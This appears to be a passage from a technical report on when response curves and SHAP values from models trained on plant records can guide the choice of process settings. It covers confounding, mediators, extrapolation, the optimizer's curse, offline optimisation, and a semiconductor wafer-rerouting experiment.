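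Duplicate columns cause a milder error. If a setting raises the outcome by 2 per unit and the table contains two identical copies of it, a linear model fits equally well with slopes of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or any other pair that adds to 2. The response curve for one copy shows only that copy's slope. Columns linked by arithmetic, such as feed rate, batch time and total feed, cause a similar problem because nobody can change one and hold the other two fixed.

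The right inputs also depend on which setting is under study. Suppose a moulding recipe sets the holding time according to the barrel temperature, and both affect faults. Barrel temperature then confounds the effect of holding time, while holding time mediates part of the effect of barrel temperature. A model with both as inputs can give the full effect of holding time, but only part of the effect of barrel temperature. An engineer who uses one model to draw response curves for every setting will therefore often get curves that estimate different quantities.

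Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, found a condition that doesn't require knowing which inputs affect which. If the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, then changing one input in the model while holding the others fixed gives a causal effect. For holding time, this is the effect among batches at a given barrel temperature. For barrel temperature, it is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of changing the temperature while the plant also keeps holding time fixed. Under the same condition, the model's prediction for a combination of inputs is also the fault rate the plant would get by imposing all of them. This helps a plant that intends to fix its whole recipe, but few plants can be confident that they have recorded every direct cause.

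Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied when a change in a model's prediction reveals a direct cause. They averaged the change in the model's output as one input switched from 0 to 1. They prove that this average is non-zero only for direct causes if there are no hidden variables, no input is a consequence of the outcome, and the model reproduces the true probabilities. If a direct cause is unrecorded and has no recorded cause or effect to serve as a proxy, they consider a causal reading impossible. Even when all three conditions hold, a setpoint that acts only through the melt temperature is not a direct cause, and its curve is flat if the model includes the melt temperature, so a flat curve does not show that changing a setting has no effect.

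### A mediator that reverses the curve

Let X be a heater setpoint, M the measured temperature of the melt and Y a defect score, all in arbitrary units:

M = 2X + noise

Y = −X + M + noise

A model trained on X and M learns f(x, m) = −x + m. Its partial dependence on X holds every M at its recorded value, so the curve slopes downwards by 1 per unit. But a plant that raises the setpoint also raises the melt temperature. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

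Y = −X + 2X + noise = X + noise

so imposing a higher setpoint raises the defect score by 1 per unit.

If the recorded setpoints run from about 0 to 10 and average 5, then M averages 10 and the partial dependence is 10 − x. An engineer who wants an average defect score of at most 4 would therefore choose setpoints of 6 or more. The actual average at those setpoints is 6 or more, and only setpoints of 4 or less meet the target. This error occurs even though the model fits perfectly and there is no confounder. The curve would slope the wrong way even if the plant had chosen every setpoint at random, although a plain plot of Y against X would then be right. Removing M from the model corrects the response curve.

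The downward curve would give the effect of raising the heater setpoint if the plant had a separate cooling system that kept the melt at a constant temperature. The defect score would then fall by 1 per unit. Zhao and Hastie found a similar contrast in data on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves fall, mainly very close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay more for a short journey when everything else is equal, but that central areas have drawbacks, such as crime. A household that moves closer to the centre also gets those drawbacks, just as a plant that raises the setpoint also gets a hotter melt.

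### Causal Dependence Plots

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) proposed response curves that let the other inputs change in response to the one under study. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, with an equation for each input that the setting affects. For each value on the horizontal axis, a program computes what those inputs would have been in every row of the table, passes the new rows to the predictive model, and averages the predictions.

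In the heater example, take a batch that ran at X = 3 with M = 7. Since 2 × 3 = 6, the noise in M was 1 for this batch, and the program keeps it at 1. If the setpoint had been 5, M would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The three main kinds of curve combine the old and new values differently:

| Curve | X | M | Prediction | Change from the recorded batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded batch | 3 | 7 | 4 | |
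| Total dependence | 5 | 11 | 6 | +2 |
| Natural direct dependence | 5 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| Natural indirect dependence | 3 | 11 | 8 | +4 |

The total curve therefore has a slope of +1 per unit, the direct curve −1 and the indirect curve +2. An engineer choosing a setpoint normally wants the total curve.

The direct curve in this example is the same as the partial dependence curve, and Loftus and colleagues prove that the two always match. To draw a direct curve, the program changes the setting, lets its consequences change, and then resets those consequences to their recorded values. This leaves a row in which only the setting has changed, the same row that partial dependence uses. The proof works for any causal diagram, so it gives partial dependence a causal meaning without requiring the back-door criterion. That meaning applies only to the model's prediction, not to the real outcome. In the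 furnace records without feed quality, temperature is the only input and has no recorded consequences, so the total and direct curves are identical, and both show the misleading 18.5% and 13%.

The curves can slope in opposite directions in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells and plotted its prediction for one protein against the level of another, PKA. The total curve rose, while partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP all showed an overall fall.

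To draw a total curve, an engineer must know which inputs the setting affects and by how much, but not what causes the outcome. Mistakes about those effects make the curve wrong. In the heater example, an engineer who left out the arrow from X to M would get a total curve with a slope of −1. The slope would also be −1 if the arrow were reversed, so that operators chose the setpoint in response to M. It would then be the correct effect of imposing X, because M would be a confounder and the model already adjusts for it. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two plants can produce identical records, so the engineer needs knowledge of the process, or an experiment, to tell whether raising the setpoint makes the outcome better or worse.

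Loftus and colleagues also tested incorrect causal diagrams. In a simulation with two mediators, reversing one arrow gave misleading curves even though the predictive model had the right form. They then applied an algorithm that infers a causal diagram from patterns of statistical independence to a set of breast cancer records. It could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape, so they drew the curves with the arrow each way and with no arrow. The total effect of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis depended on which diagram they used. They recommend plotting the range of curves across all the plausible diagrams. This shows the uncertainty about the diagram, but the range could miss the true effect if the correct diagram is not among those considered. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that a suitable causal model can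 be hard to identify in real applications.

### Should an explanation describe the model or the world?

Researchers disagree about what these plots are for. Loftus and colleagues want to explain a model's predictions, which helps a regulator check whether the model discriminates or an engineer find out why it flagged a batch. For these purposes, a curve that accurately shows a model's mistake is useful. Zhao and Hastie instead want to learn about the process that produced the data. They distinguish three meanings of an input's importance: how much it changes the model's output, how much it contributes to accuracy, and how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on it. They regard only the last as a question about science.

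The same disagreement arises over how to calculate SHAP values. The formula uses the expected prediction when only some inputs are known, so an analyst must choose whether to draw the unknown inputs from all the rows, as partial dependence does, or only from rows with similar values of the known inputs. Drawing from all the rows describes the model more closely, since an input that the model never uses gets no credit. Drawing from similar rows preserves the relations between inputs in the data, but can give credit to an unused input that is correlated with a used one.

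Neither option gives the true effect of imposing the heater setpoint, which is +1. With the first, the SHAP value of X is −(x − 5), with a slope of −1. With the second, and very little noise in M, the formula splits the combined effect equally between X and M, so the SHAP value of X is 0.5 × (x − 5), with a slope of +0.5. No rule for filling in inputs can fix this in general, because a plant where X causes M and a plant where M causes X can have the same records and the same model. Any method that uses only the records and the model will give both plants the same curve, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

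SHAP values are also easy to misread even when they are used only to describe the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers, including that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's SHAP value. For a batch at the average setpoint of 5, the first option gives X a SHAP value of zero, but raising the setpoint by one unit lowers the prediction by 1. The paper concludes that interpreting an attribution causally requires a separate, explicit causal model.

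An accurate description of the model helps an engineer decide whether to trust it, and may reveal that the model relies on a column it should not include. Engineers who want to change a setpoint still need a separate argument that the change would cause the predicted effect.

### A simulation with known effects

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tested SHAP plots on simulated data, where they knew every true effect. The article is on the SHAP software's website, and SHAP's developer, Scott Lundberg, is a co-author. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, trained an XGBoost model on eight inputs to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP plots with the results of fixing each input in the simulation. They withheld from the model how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs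 the customer had encountered.

| Input | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | None, as it is unrelated to the other causes |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Sales staff gave larger discounts to customers with less need |
| Bugs reported | Positive | Zero | Customers who needed the product reported more bugs |
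| Advertising spend | Positive | Zero | It summarises product usage and the time since the last upgrade |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model also had customer interactions, a mediator |

Discounts and bug reports have a hidden confounder, as the furnace does when feed quality is left out of the model. The effect of sales calls has a mediator, and the plot was closer to the true effect when the team trained a model on sales calls alone.

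The response curve for advertising spend is also wrong, which is more surprising. The model had both of the variables that determined advertising spend, so the back-door criterion was met and a perfectly fitted model would have shown no effect. But XGBoost favours simple models, and it could use advertising spend, a single column that summarised two real causes, in place of both. A curve can therefore be wrong even when the model has all the necessary inputs, if the algorithm can predict well without using them properly. A method designed to estimate causal effects found no evidence that advertising mattered, although it still got the sign of the discount effect wrong.

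Dillon and colleagues advise including a variable when its place in the diagram is unknown. They argue that wrongly including one tends to hide or divide a real effect, while wrongly omitting one tends to suggest an effect that does not exist. This advice is less reassuring for choosing an operating range, because hiding an effect can make a harmful setting look safe. Wrongly including a variable can also do more than hide or divide an effect. In the heater example, including the mediator reversed the effect, and including the recheck column created an effect where there was none. An engineer who cannot place a column in the diagram would do better to draw the curve with and without it. If the two curves lead to different ranges, the records are not enough to choose between them.

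### How people read explanations

Two experiments suggest that people take explanations of a model as advice about what to change. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors with no mention of AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

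Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. The prediction alone did not significantly change their recommendations (p = 0.74). The explanations made their recommendations stronger (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change how well they thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36).

In a second experiment, with 271 people, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors might not cause higher salaries. Among those who saw explanations, the note lowered recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the same level as among people who had seen only the prediction. A similar warning would be easy to add beside a response curve, but an engineer could not use it to identify which curves were wrong.

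In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision, including an ICE curve. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when a question went beyond what the explanations showed, they often relied on assumptions, such as treating the shape of an ICE curve as a measure of the input's importance. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct this mistake. The team then built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond what an explanation shows. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

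Neither team tested plant engineers or asked anyone to choose an operating range. Tešić and Hahn used sentences rather than plots, and Xuan and colleagues studied misreadings in general, not just causal ones. Engineers also know far more about their process than volunteers know about a credit model, which may protect them when a curve contradicts that knowledge. In the first salary experiment, explanations made no significant difference for education and job sector, where people already had firm views about cause and effect. The protection is probably weakest for unfamiliar settings. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as strong an influence in subjects that people know less well.

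## What goes wrong when the chosen setting lies outside normal operation?

The model has little or no data on settings outside the plant's normal operation, and the response curve usually doesn't show this. Choosing the setting with the lowest predicted fault rate adds to the problem, because this tends to favor settings whose fault rates the model underestimates.

### Four ways the data can shift

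Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Imposing a setting is itself a shift, even at a temperature the plant runs every day. The probability that a batch has conditions c, setting x and outcome y is a product of three factors:

p(c, x, y) = p(c) × p(x | c) × p(y | x, c)

The three factors, from left to right, describe the incoming conditions, how the plant chooses a setting for them, and how the process responds. Imposing a setting replaces only the middle factor. In the furnace example, this changed the mix of feed at the high temperature but not the response to heat.

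Three more shifts can happen at the same time, and the records give different amounts of warning about each:

| Shift | Example | What the records can reveal beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of conditions at a familiar setting | Dirty feed runs hot as often as clean feed | The effect of the new mix, if the plant recorded feed quality |
| Value never run | 270 °C, when no batch exceeded 240 °C | That the value is missing, but not its effect |
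| Combination never run | Damp resin at 220 °C, when only dry resin ran that cool | That the combination is missing, if the plant recorded moisture |
| Changed process | Worn insulation, or operators who respond to a new rule | Wear that has already begun, but not a response to a future rule |

Suppose a moulding plant fixes the barrel temperature at 230 °C, and operators who used to raise the temperature for damp resin now hold the mould closed longer instead. The longer holding time might prevent faults or cause new ones. An engineer can't tell which from the old records if nearly every batch at 230 °C had the usual holding time. The engineer can check for gradual drift by training a model on older records and testing it on the latest months, but that test can't show how operators will react to a rule that hasn't been introduced yet.

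### How a curve hides missing combinations

Consider an invented plant that always raises temperature and pressure together. On scales from 0 to 10, temperature t equals pressure p in every batch. The records have equal numbers of batches at each whole number, and 5% of them are faulty at every level. Three very different models fit these records equally well:

| Predicted fault rate | Partial dependence at t = 0 | At t = 5 | At t = 10 | Change in ALE from 0 to 10 |
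|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | None |
| 5% + 0.4% × (t − p) | 3% | 5% | 7% | Up 4 points |
| 5% + 0.1% × (t − p)² | 8.5% | 6% | 8.5% | None |

All three models predict 5% for every recorded batch. But calculating partial dependence at t = 0 pairs that temperature with all eleven pressures, ten of which never occurred with it. With a fault limit of 4%, the second model gives an operating range of t ≤ 2.5. Changing its coefficient from 0.4 to −0.4 moves the range to t ≥ 7.5, and the model still fits the records perfectly.

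ALE moves each batch only half a unit either side of its recorded temperature, which removes the false rise at both ends of the third model's curve. It doesn't help with the second model, whose ALE curve has the same slope as its partial dependence curve. In the records, temperature never changed without pressure changing too, so the data don't determine that slope.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE curves for independent inputs, and ALE as a robust alternative for correlated ones. This advice is reasonable if the correlated inputs sometimes move separately, but if they never do, ALE still extrapolates beyond the data, though over a shorter distance than partial dependence and ICE curves.

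Another option is to plot the average prediction among the batches that ran at each temperature. Apley calls this a marginal plot and warns that it mixes the effects of correlated inputs. For this plant, it would be flat at 5% for all three models. It would show the average prediction when temperature and pressure are raised together, which may be all the plant intends to do.

A correlation table will not always reveal missing combinations of settings. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* points out that two inputs can depend strongly on each other even when their correlation is near zero. If a plant used high pressure at both very low and very high temperatures, the correlation could be zero even though no batch combined high pressure with a moderate temperature. A scatter plot would show the gap. The paper also warns against evenly spaced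 grids, which can place points between a few extreme values and the rest of the data, and recommends quantiles of the recorded settings instead.

### What models predict where there is no data

A decision tree divides the temperature scale at cut-offs learned from the records. If the highest cut-off is 236 °C, batches that are otherwise identical get the same prediction at 240 °C as at 400 °C. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, so their curves go flat beyond the data.

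Many neural networks instead continue a trend. In a common type, each unit's output is a straight line on either side of a bend, so the whole network's output follows a straight line far enough from the data. Suppose the network's predicted log odds of a fault are −3 at 240 °C and fall by 0.05 per degree above that. It predicts a fault rate of 4.7% at 240 °C, 1.8% at 260 °C and 0.7% at 280 °C, while a tree model that also predicts 4.7% at 240 °C stays at that value.

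If the resin begins to scorch at 255 °C, both models are wrong. With a limit of 5%, the flat curve gives an operating range with no upper end, although it may look like the more cautious of the two.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* tests how far someone can reshape a partial dependence curve by changing a model only where there is no data. The method first trains a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, in which each input is drawn independently. The altered model keeps its original prediction for any row that the classifier labels real, and gives a substitute prediction g for the others. If a share λ of the rows used for one point on the curve are artificial, and the original model averages ρ on the rest, the substitute that produces any desired height is

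g = [desired height − (1 − λ) × ρ] / λ

For example, suppose 60% of the rows at some temperature are artificial and the model predicts an average fault rate of 10% on the other 40%. Setting g to zero lowers the curve to 0.4 × 10% = 4%, without changing any prediction for a realistic batch.

This can work even when the inputs are not strongly correlated. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of five inputs plus noise, a sixth input had no effect, and every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3. The altered model had a roughly flat curve for one of the five real causes and a steeply rising curve for the irrelevant input, yet it matched about 92% of the original model's predictions on held-out data. Plotting every ICE curve can expose such changes, but in a test on criminal records they were largely hidden in the 10th and 90th percentile curves.

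The experiment shows that the records do little to constrain a curve that averages over regions with no data, even when the model predicts real batches well. However, a plant's engineers have no reason to falsify their own curves, and ordinary training is not designed to find the most misleading model that fits the records.

### The optimizer's curse

The best of several estimates tends to be too optimistic, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a plant compares ten temperatures that all have a true fault rate of 10%, using 225 batches at each. The standard error of each estimate is then 2 percentage points. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the truth, so the temperature that looks best will have an estimated fault rate of about 6.9%. If the plant adopts that temperature, the fault rate will still be about 10%.

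The error grows with the number of settings compared:

| Settings compared, all with a true fault rate of 10% | Average apparent rate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 5.0% |

Reading a range off the curve has the same problem. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten temperatures appears to meet a limit of 8%, even though none does.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical. If true fault rates vary between settings with standard deviation τ around an average of 10%, and each estimate has standard error s, the corrected value is

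10% + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (estimate − 10%)

With τ = 1 point and s = 2 points, an estimate of 6.9% becomes 9.4%. The expected disappointment is smaller when some settings really are much better than others. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation in 2007.

The winner's curse can also arise without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited data, no noise and settings chosen at random. In plant terms, output rises in a straight line with a setting t until t reaches a turning point close to 1, then falls steeply to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to the records. With the turning point at 0.98, the paper's formulas give a line that explains about 92% of the variation in output. The line is highest at t = 1,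 where it predicts 99% of the maximum output but the plant would produce nothing.

If one model is fitted to half the records to choose the setting and a second is fitted to the other half to check it, the check will miss the error because both models fit the same line. Looking at the actual outcomes near t = 1 would expose it. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by counting held-out faults within their proposed ranges, although their count is still open to confounding.

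Many researchers rely on the weaker check. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and to predict the improvement. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy in support of their results.

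The same team built a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could beat a random one. When they applied a published method to it, they still got estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in earlier studies of real data. The real gains may still exist, since one of the teams behind those studies later established gains with estimates that did not rely on a model.

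### Searching a learned model for better settings

Engineers who adjust many settings at once usually let a computer search the model. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation, where "offline" means that the search uses only existing records. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes two stages, fitting a model to the records and then optimising over the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the field and give the usual search rule for maximising a predicted score:

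new settings = old settings + step size × slope of the model at the old settings

To minimise faults, the program subtracts the last term instead. It repeats the step many times, and nothing in the rule keeps the search near the data. If the model predicts a false dip in faults where there are no data, the search may move into it. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking, the counterpart of the optimizer's curse for a continuous range of settings. A search over several settings compares far more candidates than an engineer reading one curve, so it has many more chances to choose a setting because of a prediction error.

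A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a poor choice of setting. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about a class of convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimise when a program can measure them directly. The functions in this class take values between 0 and 1, and an algorithm can learn them accurately on average from a manageable number of samples. But when there are many inputs, no algorithm can use a similar number of samples to guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples almost never reveal the part of the function that determines where the minimum is.

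This is a worst-case result, and a plant adjusting one or two settings with a smooth effect has an easier problem. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for a standard search on convex functions, the model's slopes need to be accurate only at the points the search visits. However, the search path depends on the fitted model, so an engineer can't know in advance where the slopes must be accurate, or confirm afterwards that they were without taking measurements there.

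### Keeping the search close to the records

**Density limits** exclude settings with too few comparable batches. For each candidate temperature, an engineer checks whether each batch has a close match, meaning a batch with similar recorded conditions that ran near that temperature. If only 620 of 1,000 batches have a close match at 220 °C, the curve there depends on extrapolation for the other 38%. The engineer drops every temperature where the share of batches with a close match is below a chosen minimum, such as 90%, before reading a range off the curve.

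Finding close matches gets much harder as inputs are added. Hong and colleagues had 16 inputs and 3,995 training records. Dividing each input into three levels would give about 43 million combinations, nearly all of them containing no records. With this many inputs, an engineer could train a classifier to separate real rows from artificial ones, as in the work on misleading curves, and use it to flag unsupported predictions.

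**Trust regions** limit how far a new policy can move from current practice, for example to within 3 °C of the temperature the operators would have chosen. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a new policy close to the one that produced the data because larger differences between the two leave fewer records of what would happen under the new policy, which makes its estimated benefit more uncertain.

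**Conservative objectives** change how the model is trained. A method by Trabucco and colleagues, as described by Kim and colleagues, searches for inputs with attractive predictions and adds a penalty to the training loss that makes those predictions less attractive. For fault rates, the penalty raises any suspiciously low predictions the search finds. Training still fits the model to the outcomes of recorded batches, so the penalty changes predictions most where there are no records.

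**Uncertainty penalties** leave the model alone and change the score used to choose a setting:

score = predicted fault rate + k × uncertainty

A common measure of uncertainty is the spread of predictions among several models trained on different samples of the records. Suppose the average prediction is 5% at 230 °C with a spread of 0.5 percentage points, and 3% at 260 °C with a spread of 3 points. With k = 2, adding twice the spread to each average gives scores of 6% and 9%, so the engineer chooses 230 °C.

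Checking how much the models disagree can fail to catch a setting outside the data. Tree models' predictions all go flat there, often at similar values, so their spread can stay small at temperatures the plant has never run. A limit based on data density would still exclude those temperatures.

Another approach is to make the model smoother, so that small changes in its parameters don't change its predictions sharply. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao and Nguyen (2025) report improvements of up to 9.6% on benchmark tasks when existing methods include a term that encourages this smoothness. Qian and colleagues' method, which concentrates training on plausible search paths, had the best average rank (3.1) among 25 methods on five benchmark tasks, though it was not the best on every task. *ROOT* (2025) notes that the limited amount of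 offline data restricts all these approaches.

A method that avoids unfamiliar settings will reject good ones along with bad ones, and the only way to tell them apart is to try them deliberately.

### A press-hardening study

How much a cautious method can learn depends on how varied past operation was. Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, using a simulation of press hardening, in which a cooled die shapes and hardens hot steel sheets. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The offline version uses only stored records of past actions and results.

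Before each part, the controller received the temperatures of the sheet and the die. It then set the forming time and the die's cooling time to 5, 10 or 15 seconds each, which gave nine possible actions. A part counted as defective if it was still above 160 °C after forming. The reward fell by one point per second and by 10,000 points per defective part.

Nievas and colleagues first trained an adaptive controller to serve as the existing policy. They used it to generate five datasets of 20,000 cycles each, replacing its choice with a random action in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of cycles. They trained a new policy on each dataset with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Finally, they ran every policy on 50 simulated batches of 50 parts:

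| Policy | Total time (seconds) | Defective parts out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed times, as in standard industry practice | 75,000 | 0 |
| Existing adaptive controller | 68,090 | 2 |
| Trained on data with 0% random actions | 67,800 | 0 |
| 20% random actions | 67,690 | 0 |
| 40% random actions | 67,495 | 0 |
| 60% random actions | 68,045 | 0 |
| 80% random actions | 72,735 | 0 |

The best new policy came from data with 40% random actions, but it was less than 1% faster than the existing controller. The differences between the policies trained with 0%, 20% and 40% random actions are even smaller, and the table has only one trained policy for each dataset, so their order could be partly luck. The result for 80% is much clearer, because that policy was about 7% slower than the existing controller. Nievas and colleagues attribute this to unstable learning from very random data.

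Even the dataset with no random actions contained varied times, because the existing controller adjusted them to the temperatures. Nievas and colleagues did not train a policy on records from the fixed-time process, which they considered unsuitable because it had no exploration. Many plants hold their settings nearly constant, so their records may resemble those of the fixed-time process more than any of the five datasets.

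The simulation also had no hidden confounding, because the existing controller chose its actions from the sheet and die temperatures, and the new policies received both. The study therefore tests whether an algorithm can handle gaps in the records, but not whether it can handle an operator who reacts to something the plant never recorded.

### Why caution does not remove confounding

All of these remedies depend on how well the records cover a setting, and in the furnace example the records cover the harmful setting very well. If the plant had 10,000 hot batches with a recorded fault rate of 13%, the standard error would be about 0.34 percentage points. Adding a penalty of two standard errors gives 13.7%, still below the 15% limit, so a cautious method would accept a temperature with a true fault rate of 25% when imposed on every batch. A density limit would also allow this temperature, because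 half of all batches already run hot.

Reweighting the records to imitate a new policy has the same limitation. Bastani and colleagues note that when analysts have to estimate the probability of each past decision, the method assumes there are no unobserved confounders.

A trust region limits the damage by limiting the size of the change. Suppose the furnace plant moves only 100 of its 1,000 cool batches, chosen at random, to the high temperature. Based on the recorded fault rates of 18.5% for cool batches and 13% for hot ones, this would be expected to prevent 5 or 6 faults. But about 90 of the 100 batches have dirty feed, so the expected number of faults among the 100 rises from 18.5 to 37. The change is still harmful, though far less so than running every batch hot.

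## What happened when settings suggested by observational data were imposed?

Imposing the suggested settings has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. A semiconductor plant raised its yield on a test batch by sending wafers to the machines that a model had linked to higher yield. Kidney patients with higher haemoglobin levels lived longer, but trials that aimed for those levels found no survival benefit and some harm.

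### Rerouting wafers at a semiconductor plant

For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The plant processes thin silicon slices called wafers in batches of 25, and cuts each finished wafer into 62 transistor chips. The records covered 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 parameters from 200 processes. The outcome was the yield, the share of chips that pass a final electrical test. To keep the real yields confidential, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average rescaled yield was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3.

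The team trained gradient-boosted trees on 957 batches and tested them on the other 240. The average error was 6.2 units, against 7.5 for the best linear models and 9.1 for always predicting the mean. They then calculated SHAP values and scored each process by adding up the contributions of its parameters:

importance of a process = sum over its parameters j of the average of |φⱼ| across batches

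An implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon to change its conductivity, scored highest at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30. Of the 200 processes, 159 scored below 0.1. Testing was expensive and the plant was busy, so Hitachi ABB agreed to try only two changes, one in each of the top two processes.

Nobody could set the important parameters in these processes directly, because they were all measurements. The plant's engineers suggested that the measurements depended on which machine had done the work, so the team looked for better machines instead of better parameter values. For each machine, they averaged the SHAP values of the whole process over the batches that had gone through it:

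| Process | Machine | Average contribution to predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
| Implantation | QI614 | −11.42 |
| Implantation | QI615 | +2.40 |
| Etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
| Etching | QP212 | +1.57 |
| Etching | QP232 | −12.54 |
| Etching | QP233 | −13.48 |

According to the model, QI615 and QP212 were therefore the better machines. Held-out batches that had gone through both yielded an average of 22.7 units more than the other held-out batches. Like Hong and colleagues' count of defects, this comparison uses products the plant had already made. Senoner and colleagues considered it insufficient and then ran an experiment.

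The plant made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six, one for each combination of a favoured and an unfavoured machine in the two processes. All the wafers went through the other 198 processes under the same conditions. The normalised yields were:

| | Etching on QP233 | Etching on QP212 |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Implantation on QI615 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

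Both favoured machines did better than the alternatives, as the model predicted, but the model greatly underestimated the effect. Making both changes raised the yield by 47.8 units, more than twice the projected 22.7. Senoner and colleagues explain that the experiment compared the best machines with the worst, whereas the projection compared the best machines with every other route. In the table of SHAP averages, which allows a fairer comparison, the gap between the best and worst machines is 15.8 units for implantation and 15.1 for etching, or about 31 in total. The measured effect was still about one and a half times as large.

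Ranking the two processes by importance score also gave the wrong order for this batch. Implantation had the higher score, but changing only the implantation machine gained 12.4 units, while changing only the etching machine gained 47.5. The importance score averages over past production, so it depends on how often the plant used its bad machines as well as on how bad they were. Senoner and colleagues found that the worst implantation machines had run relatively more often than the worst etching machines. A process can therefore explain more of the past variation in yield but offer a smaller gain on a particular batch.

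The gains from the two changes also aren't additive, because a chip ruined in one process can't be saved in the other. Once the wafers went to the good etching machine, changing the implantation machine gained only 0.3 units. With six wafers in each group, a difference that small is no evidence that the second change helped.

After seeing the results, the plant's experts offered physical explanations for the differences between machines. The two poor implantation machines tended to contaminate wafers with particles, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers at four positions. These explanations make it more likely that the differences will last.

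### How much did the plant gain?

Senoner and colleagues' main result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that fail. The baseline for this figure is the historical average, not the control group. The six wafers that received both changes scored 86.0 on the normalised scale, compared with a historical average of 82.1. About half of the historical batches scored above 85.5, so the treated wafers did about as well as a typical historical batch. The 21.7% is therefore weak evidence that rerouting improves on normal production, although the comparison within the batch is good evidence that the machines differ.

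The gain over normal production was probably limited anyway. If the implantation contributions average about zero across all batches, as SHAP values roughly should, then about five in six batches had already gone through QI615. Switching the remaining batches to QI615 would help them a lot but would raise the plant's average much less.

Because the experiment used a single batch, all 24 wafers passed through each machine at about the same time, so a temporary fault in QP233 would look the same as a permanent one. The experiment also did not compare the two good etching machines, QP211 and QP212, which differ by only 2.4 units in the model.

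Hitachi ABB then applied the method to a different chip whose low yield its engineers did not understand. The model pointed to two etching processes, which the company's standard tools had not flagged, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This comparison covers far more chips than the experiment, but the plant kept no group of wafers on the old process, so the 51.3% also includes the effect of anything else that changed that summer. The company had also picked this chip because its yield was low, and an unusually low yield often recovers partly by itself.

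The results also depended on the choice of model. A random forest fitted to the same records as the first model gave the same two machine recommendations. But a single decision tree suggested no negative effect on yield from QP233, the machine that turned out to ruin the most chips.

Success was more likely here than in the furnace example for two reasons. First, if the plant sent each batch to whichever machine was free, the choice of machine had little to do with wafer quality, and the records are close to a randomised comparison. Second, the plant could impose exactly what it had recorded, since sending a wafer to QP212 is the same action in an experiment as in normal production. Senoner and colleagues still warn that their method relies on correlations and that only an experiment can establish whether a suggested change works.

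### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

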